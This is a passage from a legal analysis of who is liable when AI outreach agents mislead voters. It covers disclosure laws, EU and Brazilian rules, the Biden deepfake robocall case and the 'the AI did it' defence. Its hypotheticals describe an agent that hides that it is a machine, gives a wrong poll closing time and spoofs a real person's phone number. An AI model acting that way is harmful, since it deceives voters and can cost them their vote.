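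California had compared its law to the old rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez rejected both comparisons. AB 2839 covered speech that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, whereas fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was injured. His reasoning suggests that a state law on AI agents is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it punishes actual harm to a voter than if it tries to stop falsehoods from spreading.

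A companion law, AB 2655, put duties on large online platforms. The same court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and in March 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation was still urging the appeals court to uphold the ruling (*The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, 2026). Section 230 would probably protect the vendor of an outreach agent less, because the vendor's own software composes the messages.

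Federal judges ruled against two more state laws in 2026. In January, one struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the law overly broad and welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire. In September, another judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking Montana's deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

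None of this directly protects a chatbot that gives voters the wrong poll closing time, because California's and Hawaii's laws dealt with fabricated depictions, and a plain text message doesn't depict anyone.

### Labels, lies and federal pre-emption

Courts are usually more lenient toward rules that require speakers to identify themselves than toward rules that restrict speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but voted eight to one to uphold the disclaimer rules in the same legislation. The Court required only a substantial connection between the disclaimer rules and a sufficiently important public interest, an easier test to meet than strict scrutiny.

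But courts have struck down disclosure rules too. The Hawaii ruling covered the law's disclaimer requirement, as the headline of The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) shows. AB 2839 allowed satirists to publish deepfakes if they labelled them, and Mendez found that the labelling requirement compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

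A bot disclosure seems easier to defend than those labels. Having to label a satirical video as fake spoils the joke, but a campaign that must say "this is an automated assistant" can still make its whole argument. The disclosure also doesn't require an official to judge whether the message is true. Campaigns could object that it makes voters less willing to talk, and law professor Toni Massaro told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2018 that New Jersey's proposal had "legal perils". New Jersey's rule would probably still survive a challenge.

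Bans on false statements are legally riskier for the state. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers North Dakota struck down a Minnesota ban on knowingly false statements about ballot questions. North Dakota's House Bill 1204 looks vulnerable for the same reason. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), however, the Supreme Court remarked that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That remark supports a narrow law against lying about polling hours, which would also leave officials little room to take sides because anyone can look up the hours. It gives less support to a law that punishes an agent's accidental error, because it refers to messages intended to mislead.

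In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. The order can't override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling. Section 230, which long predates the order, defeated AB 2655, and the First Amendment was the main obstacle in the other cases.

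### The European Union: sponsor, provider, publisher

EU law divides the work more carefully. Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, gives separate duties to three parties:

- The sponsor, on whose behalf an advertisement appears, must declare that it is political and supply accurate information about who is paying.
- The provider of advertising services must ask for that declaration, keep records and pass the information along.
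- The publisher, which delivers the advertisement to the public, must label it as political, name the sponsor and link to a notice with further details, such as the amount spent.

In the polling-hours case, the committee would be the sponsor, and the vendor would probably be both service provider and publisher. The regulation covers messages on behalf of political actors, unless the messages are purely private or commercial, so a turnout reminder is covered even if it doesn't ask people to vote a particular way. Fines can reach 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover.

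The regulation has stricter rules for online advertising targeted using personal data. The organisation that controls the data must have collected it from the person concerned, with explicit consent for its use in political advertising. It must also disclose whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the message. An organisation using an agent at level three or four, which picks its own recipients from a voter list, would find both duties hard to avoid, although it is debatable whether an ordinary text or phone call is "online". The regulation doesn't require the advertisement to be true.

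The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build AI systems, which it also calls "providers", here meaning roughly what US campaigns call vendors. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required them to design systems that talk to people so that users are told they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The EU therefore has the first-message rule that California supposedly has, but it applies to the builder, not the campaign. Providers of systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate.

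The Act also classes AI systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour as "high-risk". This category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a canvassing route. An agent whose goal is to raise turnout among a committee's supporters fits the definition well. Its provider would have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The deployer would have to assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

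These duties most closely address the failure in the polling-hours case, where nobody checked the messages. They aren't yet in force. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Breaches of these duties or of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Brazil: no simulated candidates

Brazil's rules come from the Superior Electoral Court, which both runs elections and judges disputes about them. Since 2024, the court has required whoever is responsible for campaign material made or altered with AI to disclose this prominently. The requirement also covers chatbots and avatars that campaigns use to talk to voters. The court also forbids campaigns from simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. IONCandidate, the American product that answers texts in the candidate's voice, would therefore be unlawful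 in Brazil even with a label.

A chatbot that breaks these rules can be shut down immediately. For deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, the court can cancel a candidacy or remove a winner from office. The threat of these penalties gives candidates a strong personal reason to supervise their suppliers, and no American law described here does anything similar.

The court tightened the rules in March 2026, ahead of the general election in October. It banned new AI-made content that uses the image or voice of candidates and public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also barred AI companies from letting their systems recommend candidates, even when a user asks. This second ban puts a duty directly on developers, which most of the American laws do not.

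Brazil's older rules on unwanted messages also apply. Campaigns may not use telemarketing at any hour, and they need consent for bulk messaging. The court defines bulk messaging as the coordinated sending of the same content "or variations of it" to large numbers of people. An agent therefore can't avoid the rule by wording each message differently, a question that American law leaves open.

### Which laws would catch the wrong closing time?

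Suppose the events in the polling-hours case took place under each of these laws, and the agent never said it was a machine.

| Law | Who has the duty | Trigger | Penalty | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Person using the bot | Intent to mislead about the bot's identity and the content | None in the section itself | No, nobody meant to deceive |
| North Dakota HB 1167 | Not specified | AI that visually or audibly impersonates a human | None in the bill | Probably to the calls, not to the texts |
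| North Dakota HB 1204 | Person who publishes the advertisement | Knowing or reckless false statement | About a year in jail and $3,000 | Probably not |
| New Jersey bot law | Person using the bot | Soliciting support without disclosure at the outset | $2,500 to $10,000 per offence | Only if the reminder sought support for a candidate, party or ballot question and counts as "online" |
| New Jersey A4729 (pending) | The chatbot, so unclear | Election information without prior disclosure | $6,000, then $12,000 | Yes, if it passes |
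| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsor, service provider and publisher | Political advertising | Up to 6% of income, budget or turnover | Yes, if the label was missing |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Company that built the system | AI that interacts with people | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Company that built the system, and deployer | AI meant to influence voting | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | From 2 December 2027 |
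| Brazil's electoral rules | Campaign, with some duties on AI companies | Unlabelled chatbot, telemarketing or bulk messages without consent | Removal or shutdown, with heavier sanctions for deepfakes | Yes |

Most of the laws that apply would punish the committee or vendor for hiding that the agent was an AI. If the agent had disclosed this and then given the same wrong time, only the EU's high-risk rules would clearly have required anyone to guard against the error. North Dakota's HB 1204 directly covers false statements, but only if a person knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was.

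The volunteer in the variant would face less legal risk in the EU than in New Jersey. New Jersey's bot law applies to any person, paid or not. The EU's advertising regulation excludes political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and the AI Act doesn't count someone as a deployer if they use AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Neither law makes clear whether sending 5,000 messages to strangers can still be a personal activity.

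## The 2024 New Hampshire robocall: who was held liable

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. A person wrote the message and AI supplied only the voice, so the call wasn't the work of an AI outreach agent. But it depended on a consultant, his helper, a voice-cloning tool and three companies. Two regulators, a jury and a federal court have since considered who was responsible, and the case is the best documented of its kind.

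### From script to telephone

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, planned the call. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. The message said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump, and that "your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". In fact, anyone who votes in a primary can vote again in the general election.

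At 8:57 on the Saturday morning before the primary, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician ran it through voice software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions, the first at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

Kramer also needed a number for the caller ID. He wanted a local one, because people are more likely to answer it, and one that belonged to someone in the campaign to write in Biden, who wasn't on the ballot. He found Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, in her super PAC's filings on the FEC's website, and used her number to hide who was behind the call.

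Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, made the calls using equipment from Life Corporation, which is under the same ownership. Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters, Sullivan's number and a start time of 6:15 p.m. on Sunday. By 7:12 p.m. it had placed 9,581 calls.

Life passed some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them onto the public telephone network. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) counted 3,978 calls in Lingo's records. Lingo had signed all of them with an A, the highest grade, without checking whether anyone had the right to use Sullivan's number. Lingo relied on a one-page form from July 2021, in which Life certified that it would have a verified link to whatever numbers it displayed. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls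 by mistake, and later that the form justified the signatures. The FCC couldn't tell which explanation was true, but it found the form inadequate because it left all the checking to the customer. Shortly before the notice came out, Lingo disclosed that it had signed 13,235 calls showing Sullivan's number, more than the FCC had counted for the whole operation. The FCC had no time to verify the new figure and left it out.

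At about 6:17 p.m., a man phoned Sullivan to return a call she hadn't made. Ten more calls followed by 8 p.m., and she left a dinner to start correcting the message. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call (one with a false caller ID), but an industry group traced the robocalls to Lingo within days. Lingo named Life, which named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. The magician told his story to NBC News on 23 February, and Kramer publicly accepted responsibility three days later.

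### Penalties for a false number

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly causing a false caller ID to appear with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of violating the TCPA. Kramer would have broken the caller ID law even if he had read the script in his own voice, but not if he had used the imitation of Biden and displayed his own number.

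The cloned voice increased the fine. The FCC treated it as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive, and as one reason to double its usual $1,000 per spoofed call. It applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. Counting all 9,581 calls would have brought the fine to about $19.2 million, but the FCC considered a sample enough to punish and deter.

Kramer never substantively answered the FCC's charges, but he had already supplied most of the agency's evidence. In a recorded interview with investigators, he called using Sullivan's number "a deliberate move by me" and said he tried not to do anything by accident. He said he chose her because he knew she would "blow it up", apparently meaning in the press.

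Lingo faced a proposed fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 verified calls. It settled in August 2024 for $1 million, payable in four instalments according to Mondaq's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) reports that Lingo must now confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records. The FCC faulted Lingo for vouching for a number it hadn't checked, not for knowing what the recording said. The penalty therefore has little bearing on the carrier in the polling-hours case if the vendor's agent called from the vendor's own number, because an A rating would then be accurate even though the agent gave the wrong closing time.

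### The acquittal

The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, based on calls to 13 residents. A Belknap County jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, although he admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

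Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of unregulated AI and had thought of the call as "my one good deed this year". Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* describes his legal argument that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was only a straw poll. New Hampshire had held the primary in defiance of the Democratic National Committee. Jurors don't have to explain a verdict, so it is impossible to tell whether they accepted this argument or believed that he meant well. They had no reason to consider whether the AI was to blame, because Kramer had said in court that the call was his idea.

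### Why the companies couldn't get the case dismissed

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer and the three companies under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two New Hampshire laws on political calls. Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they plausibly amount to a violation. In March 2025 Judge Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire let every claim go ahead (*Order*, 2025).

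The companies pointed out that all three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. McAuliffe replied that section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act also forbids attempts to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, so a clumsy, unsuccessful attempt still counts. He found it harder to decide whether the League could sue, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that an organisation can't gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose something. He let the League sue because the calls had directly interfered with its work of advising people how and where to vote.

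They also argued that the call was at most misinformation, which isn't unlawful "without more". McAuliffe didn't dispute this as a general rule, but he found that the call did more than misinform, because it suggested that voting in the primary could dilute or cancel a person's vote in November, which voters might fear. This is a rather mild threat, and another judge might have disagreed. A wrong closing time contains no threat, so section 11(b) would probably not apply to the messages in the polling-hours case.

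McAuliffe relied heavily on *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl* to explain what counts as intimidation. That New York case concerned the 2020 robocalls for which the FCC fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman. Their recording, which didn't use AI, warned of legal, economic and even physical consequences of voting by mail. The New York court held that a threat needn't be violent if a reasonable listener would take it as meant to deter voting. Their fine, at $4,500 a call, was higher per call than Kramer's, though he had cloned a president's voice.

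### The opt-out line

Voice Broadcasting and Life said that Kramer alone was responsible for the content of the recording, in which an imitation of the president's voice told Democrats not to vote on Tuesday. They also said the complaint didn't plausibly show they knew what the recording said. But before the calls went out, Voice Broadcasting had suggested adding a sentence, in a different voice, telling people how to avoid future calls. McAuliffe wrote that this "strongly implies" the company knew the content of the message and had noticed that it lacked an opt-out.

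The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A calling company might add the same sentence to every client's recording without listening first, and an employee who did listen might have believed Biden had approved it. In a radio interview quoted by the FCC, Kramer said the company "had no knowledge of it", although he may have been protecting a supplier. Testimony from the employees who handled the order could have settled the matter at trial.

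The added sentence also weakened the companies' defence under the TCPA. They relied on the exemption for political calls to landlines, since all three voters had received the call on landlines, but exempt calls must still include an automated opt-out. The recording told people to press two and then to call Sullivan's personal number. The judge held that sending them to her phone plainly didn't comply, but he didn't discuss whether pressing two worked.

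McAuliffe assumed for the sake of argument that neither company had initiated the calls. Under the FCC's DISH and 2015 rulings, both companies could still be liable, depending on how much they knew and how closely they were involved. The opt-out line was the main evidence of their knowledge and involvement. The complaint also alleged that Voice Broadcasting used spoofing technology to conceal its clients' identities.

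McAuliffe held only that the plaintiffs should have a chance to prove that the two companies broke the law, and the companies settled before the court decided whether they had. The plaintiffs had already agreed to drop Lingo from the suit, so the court never ruled on whether a carrier can be liable to voters for a call like this.

### What the companies promised

Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted the court's *Consent Judgment* (2025) in May. They acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of the Voting Rights Act, but did not admit that they had violated it. The judgment requires no payment to the plaintiffs, and each side paid its own legal costs.

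They did agree to change how they work. An employee must now listen to each recorded message and check the caller ID before the calls start. If the message is threatening or the number is spoofed, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client in future and alert the authorities. Clients must also sign a statement for every number they want to display. This improves on Lingo's blanket form but still relies partly on the client's word, and a client willing to fake the president's voice would probably sign a false statement too.

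An employee who listened to Kramer's call beforehand would very likely have stopped it, because all 9,581 voters were to get the same recording, which lasted less than a minute. When an AI agent composes its words during each conversation, there is no recording to check beforehand. A vendor could test the agent with sample questions, including when the polls close, or have it read out fixed answers to such questions. Either precaution might have prevented the wrong time in the polling-hours case, but neither is the same as approving every message.

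### $7,500 for each voter

Kramer never responded to the lawsuit, and the court entered a default against him in August 2024. A defendant in default concedes the facts in the complaint, so the court has to decide only whether those facts amount to a violation and what the remedy should be. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc did this in the court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). She found Kramer liable on all four claims and calculated the damages for each voter as follows:

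- $500 under the TCPA for the unlawful call;
- $1,000 under a New Hampshire law that requires prerecorded political messages to name the payer within the first 30 seconds;
- $1,000 under another New Hampshire law, which forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from.

Relying on the FCC's findings, she then concluded that Kramer had acted knowingly and willfully, and tripled the $2,500 total. The League asked for no damages for itself. Nobody objected to her recommendation, and McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved it in November.

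Only three of the people Kramer called were plaintiffs, so he owes them $22,500 in all. If each of the 9,581 calls had led to the same award, the total would have been about $72 million.

Saint-Marc also recommended a nationwide injunction, which the court issued. It bars Kramer from organising robocalls that intimidate voters, falsifying caller ID on election calls, or leaving the payer's name out of prerecorded political messages. Another clause bans fake recordings of real people, but only in election calls that use an automatic dialling system as the TCPA defines it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Duguid*, that definition almost certainly excludes equipment that dials from a list, as Voice Broadcasting's did for Kramer. So the clause that most directly describes what he did may not cover a repeat of it, though the other clauses probably would.

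### How much the judgment proves

The result is important for the plaintiffs but a weak precedent, although the League of Women Voters called it a "critical precedent". No other court has to follow a trial court's ruling. No lawyer argued Kramer's side in this case, and he won the one time he did mount a defence. Saint-Marc also relied on uncontested FCC findings for Kramer's state of mind.

There is little doubt about what Kramer did, since he admitted it to investigators and again in court, but the law is less settled. For example, courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under section 11(b). The Justice Department told the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire in 2024 that they can, but Saint-Marc assumed this without deciding it. The damages don't depend on the answer because they came entirely from the other three claims.

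Her reasoning on the TCPA claim is more useful for judging AI agents. She held Kramer liable for the acts of Voice Broadcasting and Life, which had called on his behalf, even though he hadn't dialled any numbers himself. The committee in the polling-hours case also hired someone else to make its calls. Kramer's acquittal didn't change her conclusion, because the criminal charges came under different laws and required proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not.

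### Has anyone collected the money?

Kramer told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he wouldn't pay the three voters. He said he had ignored the lawsuit because he had already been acquitted, but the court had entered the default ten months before the jury's verdict. He had also refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine. No payment has been reported since.

The FCC can't seize a person's money itself, so it has to refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which can then sue. Such suits sometimes produce a judgment, though not necessarily payment. The US Department of Justice's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction* describes a judgment against a man named Rhodes, who had made thousands of spoofed calls. No similar suit against Kramer is known. Lingo, which has a business to protect and needs the FCC's goodwill, is the only participant known to have agreed to pay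 anything.

### The magician and the voice tool

Neither the FCC nor the plaintiffs brought a case against the magician who cloned Biden's voice, and New Hampshire charged only Kramer. The magician answered the FCC's subpoena and gave the plaintiffs a sworn statement, and he appears in the FCC's order only as "Individual-1". Kramer said the magician hadn't known how the recording would be used, but the magician had the script, so he knew it told people not to vote on Tuesday.

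In its order, the FCC identified ElevenLabs' software as the source of the voice, citing the NBC report and an analysis by the audio security company Pindrop, but made no finding against ElevenLabs. The company wasn't a defendant in the lawsuit either.

The laws in these cases help explain why, since they apply to people who place calls, falsify caller ID, intimidate voters or deliver unsigned political messages. Supplying a tool that produces an audio file is none of these. Nobody tested in court whether ElevenLabs should have blocked imitations of a sitting president two days before an election. The case therefore provides no ruling on whether the developer of a model that an outreach agent uses is liable.

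### If an agent had made Kramer's choices

Suppose Kramer had hired the same companies but given the planning to an AI agent. He supplies a voter file and tells the agent to get New Hampshire Democrats thinking about November. The agent writes the script, produces Biden's voice and selects the recipients, and Kramer never hears the recording. The agent takes Sullivan's number from the FEC's website because people are more likely to answer calls from local numbers.

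Lingo's position would be the same, since it would still have vouched for a number without checking it. The basic TCPA claim would also still hold, because a call with an artificial voice and no proper opt-out is unlawful whatever the caller intended, and the companies would still have been calling on Kramer's behalf. But an agent that knew the rules might have written a compliant opt-out, which might have made the landline calls lawful.

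A company that delivers a prerecorded political message without naming who paid for it breaks New Hampshire law even if it doesn't know the name is missing. Someone who causes the delivery breaks the law only by doing so "knowingly", and a court would have to decide whether it was enough that Kramer knew a message was going out. The claim about the call's origin would probably fail, because he wouldn't have known that the agent was displaying Sullivan's number. Without proof of knowledge, the court would also have much less reason to triple the damages. Each voter might then get $1,500 instead of $7,500, with perhaps only $500 of that coming from Kramer.

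If an AI agent had chosen the number, the FCC's $6 million fine would have been the hardest penalty to justify. The FCC had to show that Kramer knew the displayed number was false and meant to defraud or harm someone, and it did so largely by quoting him. An agent's log might show that it chose Sullivan's number to get more answers, but that would not be evidence of what Kramer wanted. The FCC would also have had difficulty arguing that he should have noticed and stopped the calls, because they were over within an hour of Sullivan's first complaint.

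If he had told the agent to keep Democrats at home, a court could infer that he meant to suppress their votes, whatever words the agent chose. That would make the Voting Rights Act claim, which rested on an attempt to deter people who voted anyway, much stronger than if his instructions had been innocent. But that instruction wouldn't prove that he knew about the false caller ID, so the fine would still be in doubt.

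The case against Voice Broadcasting would also have changed if the agent had written the opt-out line itself and sent the finished recording straight to the dialling system. No employee would have needed to suggest it, so the plaintiffs would have lost their best evidence that someone at the company had heard the message.

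## Whether "the AI did it" is a defence in court

Steve Kramer never blamed the software for the fake Biden call, and hardly anyone else has used that defence. When California considered a bill to ban it in 2025, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) identified no defendant who had won with it. The only attempt it described was in a Canadian dispute over the price of a plane ticket.

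Even if the excuse always fails, a voter who sues over a wrong closing time can win only if a legal rule makes a particular person pay for that kind of mistake.

### Moffatt and the airline chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid full price and then applied for the reduced fare. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

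The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The well-known "separate legal entity" phrase is his paraphrase, not the airline's wording. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

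Moffatt had no lawyer in this small claim, and the decision doesn't bind American courts, as *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues at the law firm Jones Walker, 2026) notes. But the reasoning about the chatbot is hard to fault, and it would apply equally well to the committee in the polling-hours case, because a committee is as responsible for a text it sends through a rented agent as for a page on its website.

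The rest of Moffatt's case would be much harder for a voter to make. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, but the committee sells voters nothing. Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares, while a voter who finds the doors locked has lost something that has no price. Most American courts also limit negligent misrepresentation claims to financial losses suffered by people who relied on the information in business dealings.

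### Why software isn't a legal agent

Employers are responsible for mistakes their staff make at work, so if an airline employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, Air Canada would clearly have been responsible. This rule is hard to apply directly to AI agents because, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, an agency relationship requires the consent of both the principal and the agent, and software can't consent to anything.

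In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided in August 2026, a federal appeals court also declined to treat an AI agent as an actor. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

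If an outreach agent is a tool, a court has to decide who was using it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the Perplexity result depended on how the product was built. The user's own browser contacted Amazon, and Perplexity's servers only sent it instructions. With a rented texting agent, the vendor's system usually sends the messages, so the vendor can't easily claim that only its customer acted. The volunteer in the variant, who runs the agent on her home computer, is much more like Perplexity's user.

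Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it, even though the agent isn't a legal person. They point out that American statutes on electronic contracts already bind a company to agreements its software makes unsupervised. They also rely on the principle that a person who delegates discretion bears the risk of how it is used. On that principle, giving an agent a broad goal would increase the committee's legal exposure, so the committee would have less of an excuse with a level-four agent than with a level-two agent.

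This seems right as policy, because otherwise a campaign could reduce its legal risk by replacing volunteers with software. But employers are liable for harm their employees cause only if the employee did something legally wrong. If a volunteer reads out a wrong closing time from what looks like an official county leaflet, she probably hasn't been negligent, and neither she nor her campaign is liable. A court that applied the same rule to an AI agent would have to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine. It could compare the agent with a careful person doing the same job. The agent in the polling-hours case would fail that test, because a careful person would check the closing time before telling 5,000 people.

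The committee might reply that the agent exceeded its authority. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the California bill, raises the question of whether owners of a "rogue AI" would try this argument. It would be weak here, because telling supporters when to vote is an ordinary part of raising turnout. It would be stronger if the agent had posed as a county election official.

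Courts can often avoid the puzzle by treating the vendor as the agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a company whose AI tools screen job applicants, on the theory that the company was an agent of the employers that used the tools. On similar reasoning, the vendor in the polling-hours case would be liable for its negligence, and the committee could be liable for it too, just as it could be liable under the TCPA for the vendor's unlawful calls.

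### Carelessness without a recognised injury

In a negligence claim, a voter would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and harm. Breach is probably the easiest of these to prove. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to examine how carefully a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored what it produced and responded to problems. In the polling-hours case, the vendor sold an agent that could discuss voting hours but didn't give it a verified list of them, and the committee never asked to see any of the texts. Supplying the official closing times would have taken very little effort.

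Both would say that nobody could have predicted this particular error. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and AI agents, argues that harm doesn't become unforeseeable just because the agent caused it in a new or obscure way. This fits the usual approach of American courts, which consider whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A false statement about voting is an obvious risk of letting a language model talk to voters.

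A voter who arrived at 8.30 p.m. could also show causation fairly easily, but one who stayed home for other reasons could not, even if she had received the same text.

The main obstacle to the voter's negligence claim is the type of harm. The ordinary duty of care covers conduct that creates a risk of physical harm, and the article on foreseeability is also about personal injury. Courts sometimes allow claims for damages over a lost vote. In *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed a Black voter to sue Texas election judges for $5,000 after they refused him a ballot. But those defendants were officials who had violated the Constitution, which doesn't bind a private committee in the same way. A court would therefore probably dismiss the claim for lack of a recognised injury, without needing to consider the agent's autonomy.

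### Suing the companies that made it

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, sometimes without proof of negligence. Courts traditionally refused to apply it to software, which they regarded as information or a service. Gervais and Nay describe how this is changing. Their main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let several claims go forward because the complaint was about the product's design, such as its humanlike manner and weak safeguards. The judge didn't rule that the companies were liable.

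The same theory is behind the twelve cases against OpenAI that a California court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Another National Law Review article notes that these cases do not concern hallucinated facts. Even if they establish that a chatbot is a product, they won't establish that a lost vote is an injury.

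Design law would give a court a sensible way to divide responsibility between developer and vendor. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare a language model that makes up crimes about a real person to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. One company may train the model, a second adapt it and a third sell the service, and each would owe a duty that fits its role. These duties include choosing training material carefully, testing, filtering and warning users, though a warning would not excuse a poor design.

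On this approach, the vendor is the better defendant in the polling-hours case. A safer design exists, since in 2024 OpenAI had ChatGPT send Americans who asked certain questions about voting procedure to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. The developer could perhaps build something similar into every model. But the vendor knew its product would be texting voters the day before an election, and the developer may not have.

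President Trump's executive order against state AI laws is unlikely to stop courts from working out design liability. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues that judges will continue to do so whatever Washington does about regulation.

### What AB 316 takes away

California's AB 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the polling-hours case, this rule would cover the developer, the vendor and the committee.

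Under subdivision (c), defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault. So the committee could argue that a voter would have stayed home anyway, that it had no reason to expect the error, or that the vendor should have prevented it.

The legislature added subdivision (c) in September 2025. TechNet, an industry group, had complained that the bill would create strict liability (liability without fault). TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. The Assembly committee similarly described the bill as removing "a theoretical defense" that would probably have failed anyway.

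The change may have weakened the law more than its supporters expected. According to the Assembly committee's May 2025 analysis, the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly lets them present evidence on foreseeability. The committee in the polling-hours case therefore can't use "the agent did it by itself" as a defence, but it can argue that it couldn't have known what the agent would do. To make that argument, it has to explain what it knew about language models and what precautions it took, though a jury might not see much difference between the two defences.

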